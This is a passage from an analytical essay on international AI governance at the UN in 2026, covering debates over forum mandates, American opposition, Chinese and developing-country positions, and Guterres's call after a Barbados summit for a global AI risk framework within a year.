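If the two lines were merged, the combined forum would probably spend most of its time on military AI, where the disputes are older and the delegations more experienced. Many foreign ministries are also short of staff, and Just Security warns of "process fatigue" after a series of UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. It would be simpler to add a sentence to one of the existing mandates to cover the misuse of civilian AI by armed groups.

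States could also have discussed the subject in the UN Disarmament Commission, where all members can draw up recommendations by consensus. Many states wanted the commission's 2026 agenda to include an item on emerging technologies and international security, whose title did not distinguish between civilian and military technologies. The United States opposed the item on grounds of national sovereignty, and the commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods.

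### American opposition and the support of developing countries

The United States argues that global governance would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments use AI for their own ends. The second concern predates the Trump administration: at the Council's 2023 meeting, American diplomats warned of repression. The concern is reasonable for a body in which such governments vote, but it applies poorly to a panel that publishes reports and a forum for discussing them, because neither controls anything.

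American officials have accepted some cooperation. By the time of the 2026 General Assembly, the United States and China had reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. This agreement between the two main competitors supports the collective action explanation, although it does much less to stop companies from rushing than a shared duty to test would.

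China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing technology. At the Geneva exchanges, it supported a new UN process on military AI and accused the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies. That accusation brought a civilian matter into the military talks, even if only for rhetorical advantage. In November 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China made much the same complaint about export controls in 2021.

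Many developing countries support the UN's role because they have little say elsewhere. None belongs to the G7, and few build advanced models. The panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and Guterres promised that the Dialogue would give every country "a seat at the table of AI".

These countries usually want access to AI as well as protection from it. Mozambique told the Security Council in 2023 that the unequal distribution of data, computing power, electricity and skills could itself cause conflict. China has offered training in response to such concerns, and in 2024 it founded a group with Zambia to help countries build their AI capabilities. A proposal that only restricted dangerous models would probably attract less support at the UN than one that also offered computing power.

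### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

A Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, which ended on 23 November 2026, pursued both aims. Its participants called for more investment in developing countries' AI capacity and proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI models. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, as Prime Minister Mia Mottley explained in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

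At the close of the summit, Guterres urged states to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them.

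The next day he took the proposal to a Security Council debate on conflict and new technology. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he said the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, and that armed groups as well as states could now obtain AI capabilities for war. He told members to use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to agree on common standards for the most advanced models and ways to verify their risks. He was asking a security body to rely on two institutions with non-military mandates, and he did not say who would respond if an armed group obtained a civilian model.

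The situation in the two-firm example requires common standards with independent checks. But the proposal came from the Secretary-General, who cannot bind states, and the United States had rejected international oversight two months earlier.

The response to Guterres's earlier deadline is not encouraging for the new framework. In July 2023 he asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but shortly before he spoke in Barbados, the weapons convention's members gave their expert group until the end of 2028. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate the framework.
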